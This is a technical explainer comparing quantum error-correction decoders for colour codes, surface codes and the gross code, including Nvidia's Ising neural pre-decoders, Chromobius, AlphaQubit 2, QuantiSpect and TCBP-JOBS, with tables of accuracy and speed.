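A triangular color code is a triangular patch of honeycomb tiles, with a data qubit at every corner of every tile. Each tile is labeled red, green or blue so that tiles sharing an edge have different colors. Each tile has one X-type and one Z-type stabilizer, and both check all the qubits at its corners. A tile in the middle of the patch has six qubits, and a tile along a side has four. In the surface code, a tile has only one stabilizer, on at most four qubits.

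With two ancillas per tile, a color code patch of distance d has (3d² − 1)/2 physical qubits, compared with 2d² − 1 for the surface code. At distance 31, that is 1,441 instead of 1,921. But a color code often needs a larger distance to reach the same logical error rate, so this doesn't mean it needs fewer qubits overall.

The main attraction of color codes is that they make logical gates simpler. Applying a Hadamard gate to every data qubit swaps each tile's X-type and Z-type stabilizers, so the full set of stabilizers stays the same and the logical qubit undergoes a Hadamard gate. Gates that act on each data qubit separately like this are called transversal. They are quick and can't spread an error from one data qubit to another in the same patch. The S gate is transversal too. Koutsioumpas, Noszko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Colour Codes Reach Surface Code Performance using Vibe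 Decoding* that both gates take several rounds of stabilizer measurements on the surface code. Color codes also simplify lattice surgery, but T gates still need magic states.

These advantages may not decide which code is better. Gidney and Jones (2023) argue in *New circuits and an open source decoder for the color code* that the number of physical qubits needed to store logical qubits matters more, because logical qubits spend most of a computation idle.

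### Why plain matching doesn't work

A data qubit in the middle of a color code belongs to three tiles, one of each color. An X error on it triggers three Z-type stabilizers, compared with two on the surface code. An edge in a matching graph can join only two detection events, so no single edge can represent this error.

In principle, the third event should help, because it gives the decoder more information about where the error is. But no known algorithm finds the most probable set of errors for a color code as efficiently as the blossom algorithm does for the surface code. The six-qubit checks are also noisier, since each takes more gates to measure.

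Gidney and Jones wrote Chromobius to get around the matching problem. It makes three matching graphs, each of which leaves out one colour, and copies every detection event into the two graphs that include its colour. An error that triggers a red, a green and a blue event then appears as one pair in each graph:

| Graph | Events it receives from the error |
|---|---|
| Without red | green, blue |
| Without green | red, blue |
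| Without blue | red, green |

Errors along the sides of the triangle trigger only two events, so Chromobius joins the graphs there. The joined graphs form a Möbius strip, which gives the decoder its name. PyMatching solves the combined problem, and Chromobius then uses the matched pairs to work out whether the logical qubit flipped. Chromobius processes about 300,000 detection events per second on one core, roughly a tenth of PyMatching's speed on surface codes.

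This method's weakness is that PyMatching treats the three pairs as independent, although one error caused all of them. Gidney and Jones tested the effect on color codes wrapped around a torus, which have no edges. Chromobius made slightly fewer logical errors when they withheld a third of the stabilizers from it.

### What changed in the network

The pre-decoder works the same way as the surface-code ones, but its input has to be rectangular. In *Fast and accurate AI-based pre-decoders for color codes*, Olle, Chamberland and colleagues shift the data qubits sideways onto d vertical lines, so that each hexagon becomes a rectangle two qubits wide and three tall. The grid has d columns and d + (d − 1)/2 rows. At distance 13 it is 13 by 19, and 127 of the 247 positions hold a data qubit.

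Both stabilizers of a tile go to the same position, usually the tile's top-right qubit, but in separate channels. The layout channels contain 1 for a six-qubit stabilizer and 2/3 for a four-qubit one. According to the model card, Nvidia's *Ising-Decoder-ColorCode-1-Fast* (2026), the network also accepts a square grid without a warning, but then produces wrong corrections.

The network has 17 layers and 2,936,580 parameters. The first layer expands the four input channels to 512. Five blocks of three layers follow, and a final layer produces the four outputs. Each block reduces the 512 channels to 128, applies a 3 × 3 × 3 filter, expands the result back to 512 channels and adds it to the block's input. Reducing the channels first cuts the filter's weights from 7.1 million to 0.44 million. Only six layers combine neighbouring positions, so the receptive field is 13, the same as the Accurate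 model's.

ColorCode-1-Fast is the slowest, despite its name, and the most accurate of the four colour-code networks that Olle and colleagues timed. They call it Model B and compare it with Models 1, 4 and 5, which have the same designs as the surface-code networks with those numbers.

Nvidia trained Model B on 6.7 billion simulated examples at p ≈ 0.004. Each covers 13 rounds of a distance-13 patch, which gives the 13 × 13 × 19 volumes in Nvidia's announcement. The labels needed one new correction because the measurement circuit adjusts the data qubits according to the ancilla results, which can replace three X errors on one half of a hexagon with three on the other half. The two sets are equivalent, but a simple comparison between rounds would record six new errors when none had occurred. The software avoids this by calculating the adjustments only from faults in the current round. It also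 leaves out the surface-code rules for equivalent errors in different rounds, because they made the colour-code networks worse.

### Which noise the results use

Nvidia's announcement includes sample code that uses SI1000, a noise model based on superconducting processors with a cycle of about 1,000 nanoseconds. But Nvidia trained and tested the network with ordinary circuit-level depolarizing noise. The table compares the two noise models, using Koutsioumpas and colleagues' definition of SI1000.

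| Operation | SI1000 | Noise in Nvidia's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two-qubit gate | p | p |
| Single-qubit gate | p/10 | not specified |
| Preparation | 2p | 2p/3 |
| Measurement | 5p | 2p/3 |
| Idling during gates | p/10 | p |
| Idling during preparation or measurement | 2p | p |

At p = 0.003, a measurement fails 1.5% of the time under SI1000 noise and 0.2% of the time in Nvidia's tests. The headline result therefore doesn't show how well the network would do under SI1000.

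### Results at other distances and error rates

The table compares Model B's results with those of Chromobius alone. The accuracy gains come from simulations in which the number of rounds equals the code distance, and the speed-ups are calculated from the single-block running times reported by Olle and colleagues. All results are for the X basis, and dashes mark distances missing from their main table of running times.

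| Distance | Physical qubits | Accuracy gain, p = 0.003 | Speed-up, p = 0.003 | Speed-up, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 | 1.79 | – | – |
| 9 | 121 | 2.88 | – | – |
| 13 | 253 | 5.56 | 2.5 | 1.02 |
| 17 | 433 | 13.16 | – | – |
| 21 | 661 | 31.21 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 1,441 | 347.74 | 7.3 | 4.7 |

The largest accuracy gain in the table was measured directly, because Chromobius makes enough logical errors at distance 31 and p = 0.003 for a simulation to count them. Only the logical error rates at distance 31 and p = 0.001 are extrapolated, and Olle and colleagues describe those as order-of-magnitude estimates. The model card gives a slightly larger gain of about 356 at distance 31 and p = 0.002. It also states a gain of "at least 2x", which isn't quite true at distance 5.

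The network improves accuracy even on small patches, but at p = 0.001 all four networks make decoding slower at distances up to 9, and Model B only breaks even at distance 13. At distance 31 and the same p, Model 4 speeds up decoding by a factor of 6.2, compared with 4.7 for Model B, so Model B isn't always the best choice on large patches either.

Even with the 7.3-fold speed-up, decoding is slower than for surface codes. Chromobius alone takes 577 microseconds per round at distance 31 and p = 0.003. With Model B, the network takes 14 microseconds and Chromobius takes another 64, for a total of 79. PyMatching alone decodes a surface code of the same distance at the same error rate in 29 microseconds per round. Olle and colleagues say that early tests of a parallel version of the pre-decoders gave running times well below one microsecond, but a faster network wouldn't reduce the 64 microseconds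 that Chromobius takes.

### Why the gain is so much larger than for the surface code

The new design explains little of the difference in accuracy gain between the colour code and the surface code. Model 4 has the same layers and number of parameters as the surface code's Accurate model. At distance 21 and p = 0.003, its accuracy gain is 15.7 on the colour code, compared with 1.31 for the Accurate model on the surface code. At distance 31, Model 4's gain is 125, and switching to Model B multiplies that by only 2.8.

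Most of the difference comes from the baseline decoder. Under simple noise, PyMatching needs at least d/2 errors to fail on the surface code, but Chromobius can fail after about 3d/7. At distance 31 that is about 13 errors instead of 16, and the gap grows with distance. A pre-decoder can make up some of this shortfall. Olle and colleagues fitted the logical error rate to p^(αd), where the ideal α is about 0.5, and found that α was 0.43 for Chromobius alone and 0.49 with Model 5 in front of it.

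Chromobius also gains very little from larger patches at p = 0.003. Olle and colleagues found that a distance-13 patch with a pre-decoder has fewer logical errors than a distance-31 patch with Chromobius alone. The pre-decoder lowers the logical error rate at distance 13 by a factor of at most 5.56, so going from distance 13 to distance 31 with Chromobius alone must lower it by less than 5.56. For PyMatching on the surface code, Nvidia's scaling formula gives a reduction by a factor of several thousand for the same increase in distance.

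The gain of 347.7 depends partly on where Nvidia stopped testing. From distance 13 upwards, each increase of 2 in the distance multiplies the gain by about 1.5 to 1.6, so a test at distance 41 would probably have produced a bigger number. The saving in qubits is more informative. With the pre-decoder, 253 physical qubits do better than 1,441 without it.

A simpler method also recovers some of the information that Chromobius loses. In *SMP*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) search the syndrome for the characteristic group of events that a single fault leaves, then lower the weights of the matching edges that represent that fault. This requires no neural network, and the extra computation grows only linearly with the size of the problem. At distance 13, it cut Chromobius's failures by about 44% at p = 0.003 and by up to 78% at p = 0.001, although the second figure is based on a small sample,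 with failures falling from about 36 to 8. The 44% cut is a 1.8-fold reduction, compared with 5.56-fold for Model B, but the two aren't directly comparable because Wang and colleagues used a different measurement circuit.

### Is Chromobius a strong baseline?

Nvidia's description of Chromobius as "the state of the art color code decoder" is fair for speed but not for accuracy. Tesseract, a decoder that searches for the most probable set of errors, is at least ten times more accurate under SI1000 noise on color codes with the same type of measurement circuit (Aghababaie Beni, Higgott and Shutty, 2025, *Tesseract*), but it is far too slow for real-time use on large patches. Koutsioumpas and colleagues' VibeLSD, which runs up to 64 versions of belief propagation and keeps the most likely answer, also beats Chromobius in all their tests, at distances up to 13.

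The most serious rival is AlphaQubit 2, the Google neural decoder in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes*. Its accuracy on color codes is close to the estimated optimum up to distance 23, and it takes less than 100 microseconds per round up to distance 27. Nvidia's pipeline takes 31 to 79 microseconds at distance 31, so their speeds are broadly similar. A smaller version of AlphaQubit 2 decodes a distance-9 color code in under a microsecond per round, while Chromobius is that fast only at distance 3.

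The measurement circuit also affects how well Chromobius performs. Nvidia uses the "superdense" circuit, which measures both stabilizers of a tile at once with a pair of entangled ancillas. Gidney and Jones found that Chromobius does better with their "middle-out" circuit, which has no dedicated ancillas. At p = 0.001, they estimated that reaching a logical error rate of one in a trillion would take 1,250 physical qubits with the middle-out circuit and 2,400 with the superdense one. Nvidia's baseline is therefore a fast but inaccurate decoder, used with a circuit on which it does worse than on the middle-out one.

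Olle and colleagues don't rely on the more accurate decoders because, they say, VibeLSD hasn't shown real-time speeds on large patches, and AlphaQubit 2 outputs only whether the logical qubit flipped, which isn't enough for decoding in parallel windows. The objection to AlphaQubit 2 also applies to Chromobius, which handles the errors that the pre-decoder leaves. As Gidney and Jones described it in 2023, Chromobius also outputs only logical flips, to save time. It would need changes before the pipeline could work in windows.

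### Can colour codes compete with the surface code?

For storing a qubit, the surface code is still cheaper. Olle and colleagues found that it reaches a given logical error rate with fewer physical qubits than a colour code with Model B, even when the surface code has no pre-decoder. Gidney and Jones's estimate for the surface code with correlated matching was 650 qubits, about half their best colour-code figure. (It is also about half the 1,249 that Nvidia's formula gives for uncorrelated matching. The decoders and noise models differ, so only figures from the same paper are safe to compare.)

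Better decoding can close most of this gap. Under SI1000 noise at p = 0.0015, AlphaQubit 2 reached a logical error rate of 7.3 × 10⁻¹¹ per round on a distance-23 surface code and 8.0 × 10⁻¹¹ on a distance-27 color code. The two patches use almost the same number of physical qubits, 1,057 and 1,093 respectively, although each round of that color-code circuit takes about twice as long. Koutsioumpas and colleagues also found similar qubit counts for the two codes, using VibeLSD on the color code and PyMatching on the surface code.

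Nvidia argues that color codes could need fewer resources than surface codes for a whole computation, even if they need slightly more qubits for storage, because their logical gates take fewer resources. This is plausible, but Nvidia has tested its network only on stored qubits. It hasn't simulated a logical gate or compared the qubits and time that the two codes would need for the same algorithm.

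Chromobius is an obstacle to such a test. Gidney and Jones's version can't decode a circuit with a transversal S gate, because it labels every detector as either X-type or Z-type and the gate creates detectors that combine the two. Chromobius couldn't decode the random sequences of logical gates in Google's colour-code experiment, according to *Scaling and logic in the color code on a superconducting quantum processor* (2024). Nvidia's pre-decoder can work with other global decoders, but all of its published gains are with Chromobius.

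## Comparison with stronger and faster decoders

Nvidia's headline figures are relative to PyMatching's uncorrelated mode. The networks are much less successful with the slower but more accurate correlated mode. Chamberland and colleagues found that putting any of their five small networks, including the two that Nvidia released, in front of correlated PyMatching increases the logical error rate.

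### Why the small networks hurt correlated matching

The cause is the strings of more than (d − 1)/2 residual errors described earlier. They run parallel to the logical operator, and any minimum-weight decoder completes them instead of undoing them. On a distance-13 patch, seven leftover Z errors in a column are enough to cause a logical error, because the decoder adds the other six.

Seven real errors in a line are very rare. But the residual errors also include corrections that the network misplaced, so a few of these can combine with a few real errors to form a line of seven.

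Such strings also cause most of the failures with uncorrelated matching, yet the networks usually help there. This is probably because the network's mistakes set a floor on the combined decoder's logical error rate. Uncorrelated PyMatching alone has an error rate above that floor, so the network can improve it, while correlated PyMatching is already below it. The network may also remove evidence that the correlated mode needs. A Y error produces events in both matching graphs, and once the network deletes those in one graph, the second pass can't use them to adjust weights in the other.

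One result in the same paper seems to conflict with this. At p = 0.006 and distances of 13 or more, Model 5 followed by uncorrelated PyMatching makes fewer logical errors than correlated PyMatching alone. If Model 5 also makes correlated matching worse at that setting, then correlated matching must be less accurate than uncorrelated matching after Model 5 has run. This is possible because correlated matching uses conditional probabilities that no longer describe the remaining errors. Alternatively, the general finding may not hold so close to the threshold.

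Model 5 with uncorrelated PyMatching is also much faster than correlated PyMatching alone. At p = 0.006, the combination takes 6.7 microseconds per round at distance 13, compared with 21.5, and 29.8 at distance 31, compared with 270.8. It is therefore 3.2 and 9.1 times faster than a stronger baseline, with fewer errors, which is arguably a better result than either headline figure. But a laboratory would have to train Model 5 itself, and Chamberland and colleagues make this claim only for p = 0.006.

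### Model 6

To improve on correlated matching at lower error rates too, the team trained Model 6, which has 42.6 million parameters, about 24 times as many as the Accurate model. Its eight layers of 3 × 3 × 3 filters have up to 512 channels and form four blocks, with connections around each block like those in the colour-code network. The receptive field is 17, so each training example measures 17 × 17 × 17. Training used four times as many GPUs and four times as many epochs as for the smaller models.

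Model 6 lowers the logical error rate of correlated PyMatching at distances 5, 9 and 13, at every physical error rate p tested from 0.001 to 0.008. At distance 17 and above, it raises the logical error rate slightly, and the gap widens as p falls. The table gives times in microseconds per round. The network's own times are calculated from the reported speed-ups.

| Distance | p | Correlated PyMatching alone | Model 6 | Correlated PyMatching after Model 6 | Total speed-up | Logical errors |
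|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.003 | 9.14 | 11 | 2.67 | 0.66 | fewer |
| 13 | 0.006 | 21.51 | 11 | 4.53 | 1.38 | fewer |
| 21 | 0.003 | 49.75 | 17 | 10.31 | 1.79 | slightly more |
| 21 | 0.006 | 92.27 | 17 | 14.72 | 2.87 | slightly more |
| 31 | 0.003 | 133.31 | 38 | 22.78 | 2.21 | slightly more |
| 31 | 0.006 | 270.83 | 38 | 38.78 | 3.54 | slightly more |

The pipeline improves both speed and accuracy in only one of the six settings, distance 13 at p = 0.006. At distance 13 and p = 0.003, it takes about 50% longer than correlated PyMatching alone. At distance 31 and p = 0.003, the network alone takes longer than uncorrelated PyMatching takes to do the full decoding.

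Chamberland and colleagues expect more layers to restore the accuracy at large distances but increase the running time. They suggest offsetting the increase through distillation, training a small network to imitate a large one, but they haven't tried it.

### A lighter network

*QuantiSpect* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the network smaller instead. It keeps Nvidia's simulated training data, label cleaning and residual-syndrome rule, and replaces only the layers in between.

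In Nvidia's networks, every filter in a hidden layer combines all 128 channels across a 3 × 3 × 3 neighbourhood, so each layer has about 442,000 weights. QuantiSpect divides the filtering among three parallel branches. One applies a 3 × 3 filter in space to each channel separately, and another applies a filter three rounds long to each channel. The third filters across space and time together but mixes channels only within groups. The idea is that data errors mostly leave patterns in space and measurement errors mostly leave patterns in time, so a network doesn't need to combine all channels in every filter. After the three branches, a small gate gives more weight to the channels that matter most.

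Each such block has about 128,000 parameters and extends the receptive field by 2. With five blocks, QuantiSpect has the Accurate model's receptive field of 13, but only 663,000 parameters and 2.84 times fewer multiplications per position.

In tests on Nvidia A100 GPUs, both networks had a threshold of 0.769%, and QuantiSpect was as accurate as the Accurate model at moderate and large distances. At distance 13 and p = 0.005, it reduced uncorrelated PyMatching's logical error rate by a factor of 1.85. Chamberland and colleagues reported gains of 1.32 and 1.76 for the Accurate model at p = 0.003 and 0.006, so the outside result is about the size expected. It isn't a fully independent check, because it relies on Nvidia's simulation and training pipeline.

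The evidence on speed is weaker. Gao and colleagues report that PyMatching decodes up to 3.11 times faster at distance 23, but that figure appears to exclude the network's own running time. GPUs tend to run divided filters like these less efficiently than dense ones, so the network may not run 2.84 times faster even though it needs 2.84 times fewer multiplications.

The smaller blocks allow more depth with few extra parameters. A version with nine blocks has a receptive field of 21 and 1.18 million parameters, still fewer than the Accurate model. It makes 31% fewer logical errors than the five-block version at distance 23 and raises the threshold to about 0.80%. This suggests that Nvidia's released networks aren't close to the best accuracy possible for their size.

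### AlphaQubit 2 and FPGA decoders

Google's AlphaQubit 2 takes in the syndrome of the whole patch and predicts whether the logical qubit flipped, without using matching. According to *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes*, it decodes surface codes up to distance 11 in less than a microsecond per round on commercial AI accelerators, and is more accurate than leading real-time decoders.

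The Fast model and PyMatching take at least 2.1 microseconds per round at distance 13, so AlphaQubit 2 is probably faster and more accurate than Ising on small patches. But its sub-microsecond result extends only to distance 11, and one logical error in a trillion requires distance 25 or more at p = 0.001.

FPGAs have handled larger code distances at this speed. Gu's neural decoder, described earlier, reaches distance 19. Other FPGA decoders work on the gross code, which stores 12 logical qubits in 288 physical qubits, including ancillas. *TCBP-JOBS* lists two of them, Relay-BP and GARI. Relay-BP runs belief propagation in a chain of stages with different settings and completes one iteration in 24 nanoseconds. GARI runs 24 randomised versions of a similar algorithm and takes 596 nanoseconds per round on one FPGA. GARI is as accurate as Relay-BP, which is at least as accurate as BP+OSD, the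 usual decoder for this kind of code.

### Decoding a whole computation on a laptop

*Real-time decoder for a MegaQuOp quantum computer using a single CPU* (Ye, Maksymov and Delfosse, 2026) describes IonQ's laptop result in detail. They simulated a trapped-ion machine with 11,680 physical qubits, which form 68 memory blocks of six logical qubits each and 20 magic state factories. They ran all the decoding on 12 cores of a MacBook Pro.

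Unlike Nvidia's, these tests cover complete computations, including logical measurements and T gates. One program used more than a million T gates on 102 logical qubits, and another made more than a million logical measurements on 408. Waiting for the decoder lengthened the programs by less than 0.3% when two-qubit gates failed with probability 0.0001, and by less than 12% at 0.0005.

The method includes running two decoders on each block. The first follows the errors continuously, using windows of five rounds and committing three at a time. The second runs only during a logical measurement, when the computation has to wait for the result. It uses windows of two rounds, so it finishes sooner but is less accurate. This does little harm because the machine repeats each measurement anyway.

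Both decoders use beam search, which follows several of the most promising explanations of a syndrome at once. *TCBP-JOBS* reports that beam search makes up to 17 times fewer logical errors than BP+OSD on the gross code.

The decoder isn't especially fast. The 102-qubit programs have 22 blocks and allow one millisecond per round, so 12 cores provide about 0.55 milliseconds of core time for each block. A machine with one-microsecond rounds would need up to 550 such cores per block. The error rates are also at least six times lower than those Nvidia used in its timings, which makes the syndromes much sparser. IonQ's result confirms that slow machines with good gates don't need a GPU for decoding, but it has little bearing on superconducting processors.

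### The 13,000-fold speed-up

In November 2026 Nvidia announced a decoding algorithm for error-correction research that it said was up to 13,000 times faster than Tesseract, the accurate but slow decoder mentioned in the comparison of colour-code decoders. *Belief Propagation-Informed Tesseract Decoding of Quantum LDPC Codes* (2026) explains that Tesseract starts from an empty set of errors and adds one at a time, searching for the most probable set that accounts for every detection event. The 13,000-fold speedup is relative to a slow, thorough setting of Tesseract on bivariate bicycle codes, the family that includes the gross code. The comparison does not involve PyMatching or the Ising networks.

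The new decoder, TCBP-JOBS, starts with ten iterations of belief propagation. Each iteration produces a new estimate of how likely each possible fault is. BP+OSD keeps only the last estimate, even though the estimates often swing back and forth without settling. TCBP feeds each fault's whole sequence of estimates to a neural network with 529 weights, which turns it into a better probability. JOBS then ranks the faults by probability and makes 15 more rankings by adding random noise. It finds a valid correction from each ranking, tries to improve all of them in parallel on a GPU, and returns the most probable one.

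The speed-up is smaller on surface codes. At distance 13, with SI1000 noise at p = 0.002, TCBP-JOBS is 65 times faster than a quick setting of Tesseract and 118 times faster than a more thorough one. It is also more accurate, failing 17 times in about 258,000 blocks, compared with 51 times for Tesseract in the quick setting and 32 in the thorough one.

These ratios compare a whole GPU with a single CPU core. *TCBP-JOBS* also compares one GPU with all 72 cores of a Grace CPU. In this comparison, the GPU's advantage for large batches of blocks ranges from 2.6 to 1,400 times and is smallest for surface codes at p = 0.001.

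TCBP-JOBS takes between 55 microseconds and 1.5 milliseconds per round, depending on the code and error rate. The fastest time is about 26 times as long as the Ising pipeline's 2.1 microseconds, so the decoder suits trapped-ion and neutral-atom processors but not superconducting ones. According to the announcement, its main use is research. It decoded a benchmark of 24.2 million blocks in 45 minutes on one GPU, which would take Tesseract about 12 weeks on a 64-core server.

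TCBP-JOBS makes more errors than Tesseract on the gross code when p is between 0.0001 and 0.0005, because it misses some combinations of four faults. The code fails so rarely at these low error rates that a few missed combinations can cause most of the failures.

### The Groq 3 LPX decoders

Two weeks later, Nvidia (2026) described decoders for Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 processors called LPUs that it designed for running AI models with very short delays. Each LPU has 500 megabytes of on-chip memory. The compiler fixes in advance what every part of the chip will do in each clock cycle, so the running time hardly varies.

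The LPUs run TCBP followed by Union-Find for surface codes, and a version of Relay-BP that handles X and Z errors together for the gross code. According to an AI-generated summary at the top of Nvidia's post, LPU decoding is more than ten times faster than PyMatching on a CPU for surface codes. For the gross code, the summary lists latency more than 100 times lower than with Relay-BP on a GPU, and iterations 14 times faster than on an FPGA. The summary carries a warning to check important information, and it doesn't give the code distance, the error rate or PyMatching's mode.

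If the tenfold speed-up applied to uncorrelated PyMatching at distance 13 and p = 0.003, LPU decoding would take less than 0.34 microseconds per round. That would be fast enough for a superconducting processor and far faster than the Ising pipeline. The LPU decoder, which doesn't use an Ising network, would then be Nvidia's fastest reported surface-code decoder.

In Nvidia's own survey, one iteration of Relay-BP takes 24 nanoseconds on an FPGA. To be 14 times faster, a 1.5 GHz LPU would have to finish an iteration in 1.7 nanoseconds, or less than three clock cycles, which is hardly possible. Nvidia is probably comparing the LPU with a slower FPGA design or using a larger decoding problem.

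The Chinese technology site IT之家 also reports Nvidia figures of up to five times better accuracy and over 20% fewer physical qubits, but gives no baseline for either (*英伟达发现Groq 3 LPX意外适合量子计算*, 2026). By the same estimate used for Ising's threefold gain, a constant fivefold gain would save about 11% of the qubits at a target of one error in a trillion and 22% at one in a million. Nvidia's qubit saving is therefore consistent with the looser target, which would suit a modest early machine, unless the accuracy gain grows with code distance.

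### Which figures can be compared

The table lists the main results. Times for the two Ising pipelines are for single blocks. Dashes mark details that Nvidia's survey and summary leave out.

| Decoder | Code | Noise | Hardware | Time per round | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model with uncorrelated PyMatching | surface, d = 13 to 31 | uniform, p = 0.003 and 0.006 | one GPU and one CPU core | 4.5–27 μs | 1.2 to 3.2 times fewer errors than uncorrelated PyMatching |
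| Model 6 with correlated PyMatching | surface, d = 13 to 31 | uniform, p = 0.003 and 0.006 | one GPU and one CPU core | 14–77 μs | better than correlated PyMatching at d = 13, slightly worse from d = 17 |
| AlphaQubit 2 | surface, up to d = 11 | SI1000 | AI accelerators | under 1 μs | near the optimum |
| GARI | gross code | – | one FPGA | 0.6 μs | equal to Relay-BP |
| IonQ's decoder | blocks of six logical qubits | two-qubit gate errors of 0.0001 to 0.0005 | 12 laptop cores | keeps up with 1–5 ms | up to 17 times fewer errors than BP+OSD on the gross code |
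| TCBP-JOBS | surface, colour and bicycle | SI1000, p = 0.001 to 0.004 | one GPU | 55 μs–1.5 ms | mostly equal to Tesseract or better |
| TCBP with Union-Find | surface | – | Groq 3 LPX | under a tenth of PyMatching's | equal to leading decoders or better |

Comparisons within one paper are the most reliable. QuantiSpect and the Accurate model ran with the same code, noise, GPUs and second-stage decoder. TCBP-JOBS and Tesseract decoded the same simulated blocks, so a difference of a few dozen failures is meaningful.

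Times from different papers give a rough ranking of decoders when the code is the same. A decoder that takes 55 microseconds per round is slower than one that takes 2, whatever the noise. But AlphaQubit 2's time at distance 11 and Ising's at distance 31 are little help in predicting which would be faster at distance 21. Times per round for different codes are also not directly comparable, because a round of the gross code covers 12 logical qubits and a round of a surface-code patch covers one.

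Accuracy is much harder to compare. SI1000 noise has far more measurement errors than Nvidia's uniform noise, so the same value of p describes different noise in each model. The reported gains also use different baselines. A decoder that makes a third as many errors as uncorrelated PyMatching may still be less accurate than one that ties with Tesseract, because Tesseract is much more accurate than uncorrelated PyMatching. Ranking Ising against AlphaQubit 2 would require a test that runs both on the same syndromes and counts the chips each one uses.

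### What a pre-decoder can do that other neural decoders may not

Chamberland and colleagues' main argument for still combining a network with matching, given AlphaQubit 2's results, is that the combination scales more easily to larger code distances. A network that decodes a whole patch tends to need more training data as the distance grows, while a pre-decoder trained on a 13 × 13 × 13 block also works at distance 31.

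The second advantage is that a pre-decoder lists its corrections, which decoding in parallel windows requires. AlphaQubit 2 returns only the logical result. This matters most in lattice surgery, where the merged patches are large and change shape from one operation to the next. Nvidia argues that its networks suit this task because they are local and don't depend on the size or shape of the input.

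The argument is sound in principle, but Nvidia has not yet tested it on lattice surgery. Pre-decoders are also not the only way to divide up a large patch. PyMatching can work in windows without a network in front of it, and *LATTE* (2025) describes another decoding architecture that scales in both time and space and needs only two threads for surface codes up to distance 17.

A pre-decoder also has drawbacks that a whole-block network avoids. Matching still makes the total time vary from block to block, and the results for correlated PyMatching show that the two stages don't always combine well.

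### Codes that need fewer qubits

The gross code is a quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) code. The surface code is technically one too, but "qLDPC" usually refers to codes that store many logical qubits in one block. Each check in these codes still involves only a few qubits, but those qubits can be far apart.

With SI1000 noise at p = 0.001 and Tesseract as the decoder, the gross code is as accurate as 12 surface-code patches of distance 13 to 15. It uses 288 physical qubits, while the patches use 14 to 19 times as many. With faster decoders, the gross code only matches patches of distance 11, which use 10 times as many qubits. Accurate decoding therefore matters far more for the gross code than for the surface code, where a threefold gain in accuracy reduces the number of qubits needed by 7 to 15%.

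Neither the Ising networks nor PyMatching can decode the gross code, because a single fault can trigger several detection events in distant places. The networks' filters rely on each fault producing events close together, in a pattern that repeats across the patch. BP+OSD can decode the gross code, but slowly. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* found that on one CPU core it stays within a millisecond per round only for small codes at low noise.

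Other kinds of neural network may do better. *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (2026) reports logical error rates up to about 17 times lower than existing decoders on the gross code, and throughput at least 1,000 times higher. According to *TCBP-JOBS*, other neural decoders for these codes have had mixed results against BP+OSD and must be retrained for each code and noise model.

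For now, the superconducting machines where Ising matters most still need surface-code decoders, despite the alternative of qLDPC codes. Most superconducting chips connect each qubit only to its neighbours, which suits the surface code. Ion and atom processors can bring distant qubits together, which makes qLDPC codes practical, but their error-correction rounds are so slow that they have little use for Ising's speed.

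That could change if manufacturers add reliable long-range connections. Decoding speed might not be an obstacle, since GARI already decodes the gross code in under a microsecond per round. Computing with the code is harder than storing qubits in it, though. *Assessing System Capabilities and Bottlenecks of an Early Fault-Tolerant Bicycle Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which each module needs extra circuitry to measure its logical qubits, adapters to link it to other modules, and magic states from separate factories. Some methods for preparing magic states use colour and surface codes, so a machine that keeps its data in qLDPC blocks might still need decoders for those codes too.
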